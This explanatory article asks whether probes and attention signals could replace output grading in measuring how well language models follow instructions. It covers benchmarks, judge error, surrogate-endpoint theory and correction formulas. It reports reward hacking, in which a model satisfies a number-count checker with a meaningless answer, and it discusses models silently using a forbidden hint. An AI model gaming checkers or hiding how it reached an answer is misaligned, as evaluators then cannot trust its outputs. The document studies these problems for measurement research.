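# Whether internal signals could replace output grading in measuring instruction-following

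## Output grading and readings from inside a model

Instruction-following is a large language model's ability to respond as a prompt asks, including meeting any conditions on form or content. A user may ask for a summary in three sentences, an answer in JSON (a text format that other software can read), or a cover letter that leaves out a certain word. A response shows adherence if it does what the instruction asked.

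Researchers normally measure adherence by output grading, in which a program, a second language model or a person judges the model's finished text. The verdict, usually a pass or a fail, is the response's graded success. It can differ from adherence because graders make mistakes.

A newer approach uses the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) could partly predict from these numbers, before a model began its response, whether it would comply. An internal signal is any quantity computed from a model's workings rather than from its text. Whether internal signals could replace output grading depends partly on how good output grading is.

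### Programs that check the answer

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test that much of the field builds on. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can check. The instructions fall into 25 types, such as "include these keywords", "answer with at least N words", "use no commas" and "answer in JSON". Within a type, the details vary from prompt to prompt, but the check stays the same. Zhou and colleagues left out requests like "write with a funny tone", which have no clear standard.

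Even simple checks give wrong results in some edge cases. Suppose the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text break an exact match, so the program fails a response that most people would pass. IFEval therefore scores responses in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks seven altered copies, made by removing the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these, and it passes the response if any of the eight versions passes. The cake email passes under loose scoring, but so can an answer that broke a word limit, since deleting a line may bring the count under the limit.

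Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction. If two prompts contain two instructions each and the model breaks one of the four, its instruction-level accuracy is 75% and its prompt-level accuracy is 50%.

By 2025 many models scored so well on IFEval that Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected overfitting to its 25 instruction types. They built IFBench, whose 300 prompts combine real user requests with constraints from a new set of 58. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. The same models did much worse on IFBench. *STAIF* (2026), for example, reports lower scores for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2.

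| Model and test | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, IFEval | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, IFEval | 87.8% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 93.2% | *STAIF* |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, IFEval | 86.4% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 93.5% | *STAIF* |
| GPT-4.1, IFBench | 38.7% | 43.8% | 42.1% | 47.5% | *STAIF* |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, IFBench | 39.7% | 43.5% | 42.3% | 46.8% | *STAIF* |

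When two models perform similarly, the choice of score can change which one ranks higher. GPT-4.1 leads DeepSeek-v3.2 on three of the four IFEval scores and trails on the fourth. On IFBench, the two models rank in opposite orders under strict and loose scoring.

Leading models now score near the maximum on IFEval. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.9% for GPT-5. IFBench scores still vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a running leaderboard from an independent testing company, ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, reported 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' broader index. *InfiX-V1*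 (2026) lists scores from about 60% to 74% for recent open-weight models.

Dong and colleagues found a small number of broken cases in IFEval. One prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the checker could count only the letters a to z. Another requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker is set to accept only responses with fewer than six. A third requires the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas. Such mistakes are easy to fix once someone notices them.

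More elaborate checkers have more room for error. *Veritas* (2026) includes an audit of graders for agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. In one benchmark, the official grading program accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one on 27 of 82 tasks. Those programs are far more complicated than a word counter, so the figure is probably a poor guide to IFEval's error rate. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rule-based checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject roughly 7 to 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting or notation.

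Even a bug-free program checks only the constraint and ignores the rest of the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required the answer to include exactly five numbers. The model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Language-model judges rated that response 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the constraint.

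### Model judges and people

Programs cannot check whether a letter is polite or a summary is faithful. For such requirements, researchers use a judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the response and a list of requirements (a rubric) and returns a verdict on each requirement. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods, using programs for countable constraints and a model for the rest. In realistic settings, most verdicts depend on the judge. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, programs alone determine 13.3% of the verdicts.

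Good judges grade clear-cut cases correctly more than nine times in ten. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) told strong models to write pairs of answers, one satisfying a constraint and one violating it. Four judges classified 91.5 to 94.9% of the answers correctly. They failed 8.9 to 15.1% of the answers meant to satisfy the constraint, but passed at most 1.7% of those meant to violate it. Some of these errors may be correct verdicts, because a model told to satisfy a constraint does not always manage it, and the researchers checked only part of the answers by hand.

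Ordinary responses are harder to judge. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated in responses that a small model had written without any such orders. Model judges matched the human label on 77 to 86% of constraints. But people had marked 555 of the 653 as satisfied, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would have scored 85%, and only three of the eleven judge set-ups did better than that. The real judges caught some violations, which such a judge would always miss, but this makes little difference to plain accuracy. When the judges erred on partly satisfied constraints, they tended to count them as satisfied, so the harshness that Canaverde and colleagues observed is not a fixed trait of model judges.

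Judges also give inconsistent verdicts. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same input with random sampling switched on, the commercial models' verdicts varied on 3 to 15% of constraints. The verdicts of two small open models varied on 24% and 35%.

Researchers check the judges against human grades, but human grading is too slow and expensive for routine use. Human graders also don't agree perfectly. Three annotators in the study by Lee and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.82 between a model judge and human experts.

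An internal signal thus has two different alternatives to compete with. A program can check simple constraints using almost no compute, and it is nearly always right about the narrow thing it checks. Everything else requires a judge, which may be wrong in a tenth of its verdicts or more.

### Activations, probes and attention weights

When a prompt says "write a résumé without the word 'skills'", output grading is trivial because a grader can search the finished résumé for the word. A reading from inside the model starts before the résumé is finished.

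A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, one of the four models that Heo and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

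A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from an activation. To build one for the résumé instruction, a researcher runs the model on many prompts that forbid some word, grades each response, and stores an activation from each run together with its pass or fail. The labels come from output grading, so any systematic error in the grader passes into the probe. A linear probe then computes

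$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b,$$

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. Training chooses w and b so that successes tend to get high scores and failures low ones. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that one can read it as an estimated chance of success.

Suppose x had three numbers instead of 4,096, with x = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) and b = −0.2. The score is 0.2 − 0.6 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.4. The sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.60, so the probe gives the résumé about a 60% chance of avoiding the forbidden word.

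Attention weights are another kind of internal signal. A layer uses them to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every token before it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the head copies more information from positions with larger weights. If a head gives the tokens of "without the word 'skills'" a combined weight of 0.30 when the model is about to write, the instruction's attention share is 0.30 for that head. Researchers usually average such shares over heads, layers or tokens, hoping that a low share reveals a neglected instruction. Attention share is a less direct signal than a probe's score because nobody has fitted it to successes and failures.

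One can take either kind of reading at different moments. Heo and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, halfway through the response and at the last token of the response, each time at an early, a middle and a late layer. The activation at the last prompt token can carry information from the whole prompt, but no part of the résumé exists yet, so a reading there, called a pre-generation reading, can only be a forecast. Halfway through, the model may have written the work history and be about to choose its next heading, which in many résumés is "Skills". At the last response token the text is complete, so a reading there could in principle detect a violation that has already happened.

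The difference matters most when the model samples its words at random, as chatbots usually do. Ten résumés written from the same prompt share a single reading taken before generation, so if three of them contain the forbidden word, that reading cannot be used to identify which three.

### AUROC and balanced accuracy

Probes produce scores between 0 and 1, while graders produce passes and fails. Researchers compare them mainly with two statistics.

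AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a probe gives three successes scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six possible success-failure pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information gives 0.5, and one that puts every success above every failure gives 1.0.

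Balanced accuracy needs a cut-off. If a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success, the probe is right about two of the three successes (67%) and one of the two failures (50%), and its balanced accuracy is the average of these, about 58%. Balanced accuracy guards against the problem in the judge study by Lee and colleagues. When a model follows 90 of 100 instructions, a predictor that always predicts "pass" has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

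AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example leaves AUROC at 0.83 but lowers the average score from 0.56 to 0.28, while the true success rate is 0.60. A probe can therefore rank responses well and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often the model succeeds.

### Three jobs for a replacement

Output grading serves several purposes, and a signal that is good enough for one of them may fail at another.

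Grading a single response is the use that depends most on each verdict being correct. An application may need to check whether a résumé avoids the word "skills" before sending it or trying again. Errors do not cancel out here, so a grader that is accurate on average can still let a user receive the wrong résumé.

Estimating a model's overall pass rate, or ranking models by it, requires less accuracy on individual responses, because wrong passes can offset wrong fails. Even a nearly perfect estimate of the rate can therefore be wrong about which prompts passed. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran Qwen3-14B on IFEval with and without a written reasoning step. The pass rates were almost identical, 76.0% and 76.5%, but one prompt in ten switched between pass and fail.

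One-sided grading errors shift a model's overall score. GPT-oss-120B, one of the judges that Canaverde and colleagues tested, failed 11.5% of good answers and passed 0.7% of bad ones. At those rates, a model that follows instructions 80% of the time would appear to follow them about 71% of the time. If the judge is equally harsh on every model, the ranking stays the same. That condition is harder to meet with probes, because each model has its own activations and so normally needs its own probe. A ranking would then compare readings from probes that may not share a scale.

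The last job is to supply a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, each response receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Guo and colleagues use the share of satisfied constraints as the score. With IFEval-style checkers as the reward, Pyatkin and colleagues raised one 8-billion-parameter model from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. But training can also worsen qualities that the reward doesn't measure. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues with five model set-ups, checker rewards raised average constraint satisfaction from 27% to 45%, while response quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. A reward has to stay accurate on the responses that training makes more likely, including those that exploit the grader's flaws. This is harder for a probe because training changes the activations it depends on, whereas a word counter works the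 same way however much the model changes.

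## What a substitute for output grading would have to show

Psychologists often replace a slow test with a quicker one. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation. The obvious check is to give both tests to the same pupils and compare the scores. They call good agreement concurrent validity, or predictive validity if the established measurement comes later. Predictive validity is the relevant kind for a probe applied to the prompt before the model has written anything, because the output is graded afterward.

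A probe's AUROC is evidence of this kind, because it measures how well the probe matches graded success. Graded success is a reasonable standard for "use no commas", which means little more than what a program checks, but less so for "be polite", where the grade is a judge's opinion. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case, in which psychiatrists' ratings are the standard for a test of "compulsive rigidity". A psychiatrist might rate a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which may be no better evidence of rigidity than the test score.

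When no standard is fully trustworthy, agreement with any one of them cannot establish whether a test works. Investigators then need several kinds of evidence for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, groups expected to differ in the property should get different scores, and the evidence should rule out other explanations of the scores. Language-model benchmarks need the same kinds of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity "may be irrelevant or even misleading". A probe trained on grades from such a benchmark starts with the same weakness.

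Cronbach and Meehl also treat two tests as interchangeable only if each contains almost no consistent information that the other lacks. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 puts 15% of success-failure pairs in the wrong order, so it is far from interchangeable with its grader.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) divides the evidence into convergent and discriminant. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same property. Two probes trained on the same grades are not independent, so their agreement proves little. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of other properties. In a 1936 study that the paper reanalysed, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching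 parts of a test of general mental alertness. The social intelligence test apparently did not measure a separate ability.

The same check works for probes. Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in lower case with at least 200 words. A probe for the lower-case instruction should match the lower-case grades better than it matches the word-count grades for the same responses. If it matches both equally well, it may be measuring how hard the prompt is. Prompt length, topic and instruction type are other possible explanations. Researchers can test these with a surface baseline, which is a predictor that uses only the prompt's visible features.

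### Surrogate endpoints

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, used in place of an outcome such as survival, which may take years to observe. Doctors need it to show correctly which treatment leads to better outcomes, and a measurement that predicts the outcome well among patients can still fail to do this.

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, describe a classic failure of a surrogate measure. People with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat are almost four times as likely to die from heart complications. Three new drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and US regulators approved them for severe cases. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them. A later trial in heart attack survivors counted deaths, and found 63 among patients on two of the drugs, compared with 26 among those on placebo. The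 irregular beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. Fleming and DeMets think the most important reason for such failures is that a treatment can affect the outcome through routes that bypass the surrogate.

Attention share could fail in a similar way. Suppose a model tends to break instructions that receive little attention, and a developer trains it to put more attention on instruction words. The share may rise without any change in what the model writes.

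A substitute that tracks the outcome perfectly within each group can still give the wrong comparison between groups. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) demonstrates this with two straight lines of different slope. For probes, suppose model A's chance of success on a prompt always equals its probe score, and model B's is always 1.5 times its score. Within each model, a higher score means a better chance of success. If the average score is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, A looks better by 10 points, but the true pass rates are 60% for A and 75% for B.

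Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a condition that rules this out. Once a researcher knows the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the outcome. For a single reading per response, with Y for adherence, S for the internal signal and M for the model that wrote the response, the condition is

$$P(Y \mid S, M) = P(Y \mid S).$$

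Responses with the same score must have the same chance of success, whichever model wrote them. In the example above, a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance for model A and a 75% chance for model B, so the condition fails.

Whether the condition holds depends on the comparison. Prentice points out that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but a poor one when comparing cholesterol drugs. By the same logic, a signal that works for comparing two wordings of a prompt may not work for comparing two stages of training.

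A probe can even be fairly accurate and miss an improvement completely. Imagine a probe that has learned only to tell instruction types apart. It predicts a pass for every keyword prompt and a fail for every word-count prompt. Further training then makes the model better at word counts:

| Stage | Keyword prompts followed | Word-count prompts followed | True pass rate | Passes predicted by the probe |
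|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 50% |
| After training | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80% | 50% |

Before training, the probe correctly classifies 45 of the 60 successes and 35 of the 40 failures, a balanced accuracy of 81%. But it detects none of the 20-point gain.

Developers can look for this problem by making many changes to a model and measuring each change's effect on both the signal and the graded pass rate. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies a similar problem for product teams, who want to know whether a change's effect on an automated evaluation predicts its effect on real users. The paper calls this predictive property trial-level surrogacy and proves that neither it nor a version of Prentice's condition implies the other.

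Learning the relationship takes a lot of data. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a release rule was supposed to keep useless or harmful changes below 5% of all releases. The rule missed this target in 20% of simulated histories when it was based on 100 past changes, and in 6% when it was based on 400. The past changes also need to be of the same kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes and shows that mixing them produces a squared correlation of 0.81 between the evaluation and the outcome, even though the two are unrelated within each class. Pooling instruction types could mislead in the same way.

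A precise measure can still predict an outcome poorly. Schultzberg had a language model rate the clarity of headlines from 183 experiments by the news site Upworthy. Random noise made up only about 7% of the variation in the rating differences between headlines, but those differences explained only about 2% of the variation in how much a new headline changed the click rate. The weak relationship is unsurprising because a clear headline is not necessarily tempting, and more precise ratings would hardly have strengthened it.

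### Probes trained on imperfect grades

A probe meant to replace output grading is normally trained on output grades, so the argument for it is partly circular. Heo and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing instructions that a program can check, but output grading is already easy for those instructions.

A strict checker might wrongly fail an email because a required sentence is in bold. If the model's activations show that it is likely to use bold, a probe can learn to predict these false fails. This raises the probe's AUROC against the checker's grades but lowers its agreement with actual adherence. Testing the probe on more grades from the same checker will not expose the mistake, because those grades contain it too.

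A defender of probes can reply that a probe need not copy every error. If the mistakes are random, a simple classifier trained on thousands of examples should average them out. To test this reply, let η(x) be the true chance of success for a response with activation x. The grader's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of successes that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of failures that it fails. The chance that the response receives a pass label is then

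$$q_1\,\eta(x) + (1-q_0)\,(1-\eta(x)) = (q_1+q_0-1)\,\eta(x) + (1-q_0).$$

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every activation and add up to more than 1, the chance of a pass label rises with the true chance of success. These label errors shrink the differences in that chance between activations but don't change their order. With enough data, a probe trained on the noisy labels can therefore rank responses as well as one trained on perfect labels.

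A probe trained on a grader's labels can be more accurate than the grader. Suppose some activations always lead to success and others always lead to failure, and the grader is right 90% of the time in both cases. The activations that lead to success get pass labels 90% of the time, and the others get them 10% of the time. A probe that estimates these two rates and predicts a pass when the rate is above 50% will always be right, even though a tenth of its training labels were wrong. But if the same grader is used to evaluate the probe, it will appear only 90% accurate. Someone has to grade a sample more carefully to show that the probe is better.

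Cronbach and Meehl describe how the thermometer surpassed the standard it was first checked against. People originally judged temperature by touch, and mercury's expansion was interesting because it roughly agreed with their judgments. The thermometer proved more regular than touch. For instance, samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually worked out a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. A probe could earn similar trust, but it would need similar outside support, such as evidence that it agrees with careful human readers more closely than the grader used to train it does.

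The averaging argument fails when grading errors depend on features of the response. Suppose a model follows the instruction in 90% of both formal and casual emails, but puts the required sentence in bold in two-thirds of its successful formal ones. The strict checker rejects the bolded sentences, so it passes 90% of the casual emails and 30% of the formal ones. A probe trained on these grades learns to score formal emails low, and more data makes it learn this more reliably.

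Real judges make at least some errors of this sort, such as the leniency towards partly satisfied constraints reported in *MCJudgeBench*. A researcher could measure the damage using instructions that programs check almost perfectly. They would train one probe after corrupting 10% of the labels at random and another after corrupting the same number in a way that depends on style, then test both on the original labels. If the derivation is right, random corruption should do little harm given enough data, while the style-dependent errors should reappear in the probe's predictions.

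### Correcting a pass rate

A probe's errors also distort its estimate of how often a model succeeds, but a researcher who knows the error rates can correct the estimate.

Suppose a probe correctly identifies 80% of successes (sensitivity 0.8) and 70% of failures (specificity 0.7). If a model's true pass rate is 80%, the probe correctly predicts a pass for 0.8 × 80% = 64% of all responses and wrongly predicts one for another 0.3 × 20% = 6%, so the estimated pass rate is 70%. For a model with a true pass rate of 60%, the same calculation gives 48% + 12% = 60%. The estimated gap between the two models is therefore 10 points, when the true gap is 20.

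The probe's estimate for the second model is correct only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel when the true rate is 60%. The probe underestimates higher rates and overestimates lower ones, so it would report 80% for a model that always follows instructions and 30% for one that never does.

To undo the distortion, let p be the true pass rate. The observed rate is

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\cdot p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p).$$

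Collecting the terms that contain p gives

$$\text{observed} = (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,p + (1-\text{specificity}),$$

and solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

For the first model this is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/0.5 = 0.80, and for the second it is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.5 = 0.60. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen (1978) used it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* to estimate how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

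The correction doesn't require Prentice's condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of statistical methods, calls that condition "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". It fails in the example because a predicted pass is a real success 91% of the time for the better model and 80% for the weaker one. The corrected rates are still right because the probe's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

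That assumption is the weak point. Suppose a third model has a true pass rate of 90%, but the probe detects only 70% of its successes. The observed rate is 66%, and a correction with the old sensitivity gives 72%. The third model then appears 8 points worse than the first, although it is actually 10 points better. Smaller differences in sensitivity can also reverse a comparison. In Schultzberg's example, a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but its sensitivity is three points lower on the outputs of a new version. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

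Reversals also occur in practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than guessing. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

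So each model needs its own graded outputs, at least until someone has shown that the error rates carry over. Developers are most tempted to reuse error rates when they compare versions of one model. The instruction-type probe in the table above shows how this can go wrong. Before training, its sensitivity was 75% and its specificity 87.5%, and the formula correctly converted its reading of 50% to 60%. After training, the reading was still 50%, so the formula with the old error rates still gave 60%, but the true rate was 80%.

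The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by a number smaller than 1. Suppose a researcher has unlimited probe readings and has graded m₁ successes and m₀ failures to estimate the error rates. From the variance formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the standard error of the corrected rate, which is roughly its typical chance error, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

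where q₁ and q₀ are now the probe's sensitivity and specificity. With 80 graded successes and 20 graded failures, the probe from the example has a standard error of about 8 points. Simply averaging the same 100 grades gives a standard error of 4 points. The researcher would need about 425 graded outputs for the corrected probe to do as well as 100 grades do alone. A probe with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would reverse the result, with a standard error of about 2.4 points from the same 100 grades. Other estimators rely mainly on the grades and use the probe only to reduce noise, which avoids most of the loss from a weak probe.

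No formula can recover failures that don't show up in the readings. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which a model judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. With zero flags, the corrected defect rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity. A probe with a cut-off so low that it always predicts success would have the same problem.

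Error rates can also change after the initial check. If a team stops grading outputs because its probe works well, it loses the data that would reveal when the probe stops working. For automated evaluations, Schultzberg proposes continuing to test a random fraction of the cases that the evaluation would otherwise have decided alone. For a probe, that means continuing to grade a random sample of outputs.

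### The ceiling on pre-generation readings

A probe read before generation will make some errors, however good it is, because all responses sampled for a prompt share the same reading. At most, that reading can indicate the prompt's chance of success.

If every prompt succeeds 70% of the time, no pre-generation reading can separate successes from failures. Its AUROC will be 0.5 apart from luck. The ceiling rises only if some prompts are more likely to succeed than others:

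| Chance of success | Overall pass rate | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every prompt | 70% | 0.50 |
| 90% on half the prompts, 50% on the rest | 70% | 0.74 |
| 100% on half the prompts, 40% on the rest | 70% | 0.86 |
| 100% on seven prompts in ten, 0% on the rest | 70% | 1.00 |

For a large set of prompts, the ceiling follows from a short formula. Let μ be the overall pass rate and D the average difference in success chance between two randomly chosen prompts. Then

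$$\text{best AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{4\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

In the table's second row, half of all pairs consist of a 90% prompt and a 50% prompt, a difference of 0.4, and the other half have a difference of 0. D is therefore 0.2, and the best AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2/0.84, or about 0.74.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.72 would therefore be nearly perfect on the second set of prompts and mediocre on the last. To find out which situation applies, a researcher has to sample and grade several responses to each prompt.

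The ceiling does not limit how accurately a probe can estimate a pass rate. A probe that gives every prompt in the first row a 70% chance of success has an AUROC of 0.5, but its estimate of the model's pass rate is exactly right.

Heo and colleagues avoided the issue by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Each prompt then has only one response, which either passes or fails, so a perfect predictor could reach an AUROC of 1.0. Their AUROC values may therefore be higher than the same probes would achieve on a chatbot that samples. Readings taken after the response is complete also avoid this limit, but by then the model has already written the text, and a program or judge can grade it.

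### Instructions that the text cannot verify

Output grading also has weaknesses that internal signals might help with. One is that it can't tell accidental compliance from compliance caused by the instruction. A résumé may leave out the word "skills" because the instruction forbade it, or because the model was never going to use it. Both cases count as adherence, since the résumé does what the instruction asked. But a developer may want to know whether the instruction had any influence, because a model that complies by luck may fail when the forbidden word is harder to avoid.

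Output grading can answer part of this question if the researcher also runs the prompts without the instruction. Suppose 40 of 100 résumés leave out the word without the instruction, and 70 of 100 do with it. Then between 30 and 60 of the 70 passes are due to the instruction, but the comparison doesn't show which ones. An internal signal that tracked the instruction's influence could, in principle, identify them.

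Output text is weaker evidence of compliance when an instruction concerns the model's processing. Suppose a prompt contains a maths problem, a note that a colleague got 12, and the instruction "do not use the hint". The model answers 12 and gives a valid derivation. It may have solved the problem independently, or it may have started from 12 and worked backwards, and the text can be identical in both cases. Removing the hint and rerunning the prompt helps if the answer changes. If the model still answers 12, it could have reached that answer without the hint, but it may have used the hint the first time.

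An internal signal is an obvious candidate here, but it is also hardest to validate because no grader can supply the usual labels. Cronbach and Meehl quote a warning from professional recommendations that someone estimating a hypothetical internal process "cannot expect to find a clear unitary behavioral criterion". Researchers would have to combine indirect evidence, starting with cases where they know the truth by design. For example, a model that repeats a hint's unusual wrong answer, which it never gives otherwise, has almost certainly used the hint. The model cannot have used the hint if researchers block all attention to the hint's tokens.

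A probe trained on such cases would also need discriminant evidence, because it might detect only that a hint is present, or that the model is about to give a wrong answer. The comparison prompts should therefore contain the same hint and lead to the same answer, and differ only in whether the model relied on the hint. Even if the probe succeeded on these staged cases, it might still fail on ordinary ones, where the hint is correct and the model could have solved the problem alone.

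If a prompt tells a model to think about the sea while copying out an unrelated sentence, a perfect copy doesn't show whether the model did so. A probe for sea-related activations might respond only because the prompt contains the word "sea". A better test would compare this prompt with one that tells the model not to think about the sea. Both mention the sea, so a stronger signal under the first instruction could not come from the word alone. It could still come from other differences in wording, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with many phrasings.

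## Probes trained on followed and violated instructions

A probe trained on IFEval could score well without detecting adherence, because each instruction type in IFEval has its own set of about 20 requests. If a model fails mostly on requests for poems, a probe can learn to detect poems. Heo and colleagues therefore built a new dataset, IFEval-simple, which combines five instruction types with the same 100 tasks. The tasks include writing a résumé, explaining photosynthesis and composing a haiku about a sunset. The instructions are to include certain keywords, leave out certain words, use one word a minimum number of times, add placeholders such as "[name]", or end with an exact phrase. The details of each instruction are adapted to the task. For example, the résumé has to include "skills", "technology" and "career", while a joke about programmers has to include "humor", "code" and "life".

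The researchers trained linear probes on 70 of the tasks and tested them on the other 30, with all five instruction types in both sets. In a separate experiment, they trained on four instruction types and tested on the fifth. The table gives AUROC at the earliest layer they tried, the 14th or 16th.

| Model | New tasks, before the response | New tasks, halfway through | New tasks, after the response | New instruction type, before the response |
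|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The pre-generation readings ranked responses fairly well on new tasks but little better than chance on a new instruction type. Later layers gave similar or slightly lower results, except that Phi-3-mini's AUROC on new tasks fell to 0.65 at the last layer.

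Four training types may be too few to learn what different instructions have in common, so Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a broader set. They report 25 types in the main text but 23 in the appendix, because they dropped the two types that combine several instructions. Each type had 20 tasks. They held out one category of instructions at a time, and the average AUROC before the response was still between 0.44 and 0.57 at the earliest layer.

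AUROC for single categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but these extremes are based on very few examples. Mistral followed "use no commas" on only 6% of prompts, about one success in 20, so its AUROC of 0.94 depends on where that one response ranked. LLaMA-2-13B answered in the required language on 10% of prompts, or about two, and its AUROC was 0.12.

### What the instruction type alone predicts

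Heo and colleagues conclude that a model has no single direction in its activations for following instructions in general, and that each type of instruction may have its own geometry. Alternatively, the probes may mainly have learned to tell apart the five types, which differ greatly in difficulty.

| Instruction type | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include keywords | 79% | 87% | 86% | 94% |
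| Leave out words | 19% | 28% | 36% | 32% |
| Use a word often enough | 86% | 92% | 91% | 100% |
| End with a phrase | 24% | 17% | 27% | 14% |
| Add placeholders | 76% | 80% | 51% | 87% |
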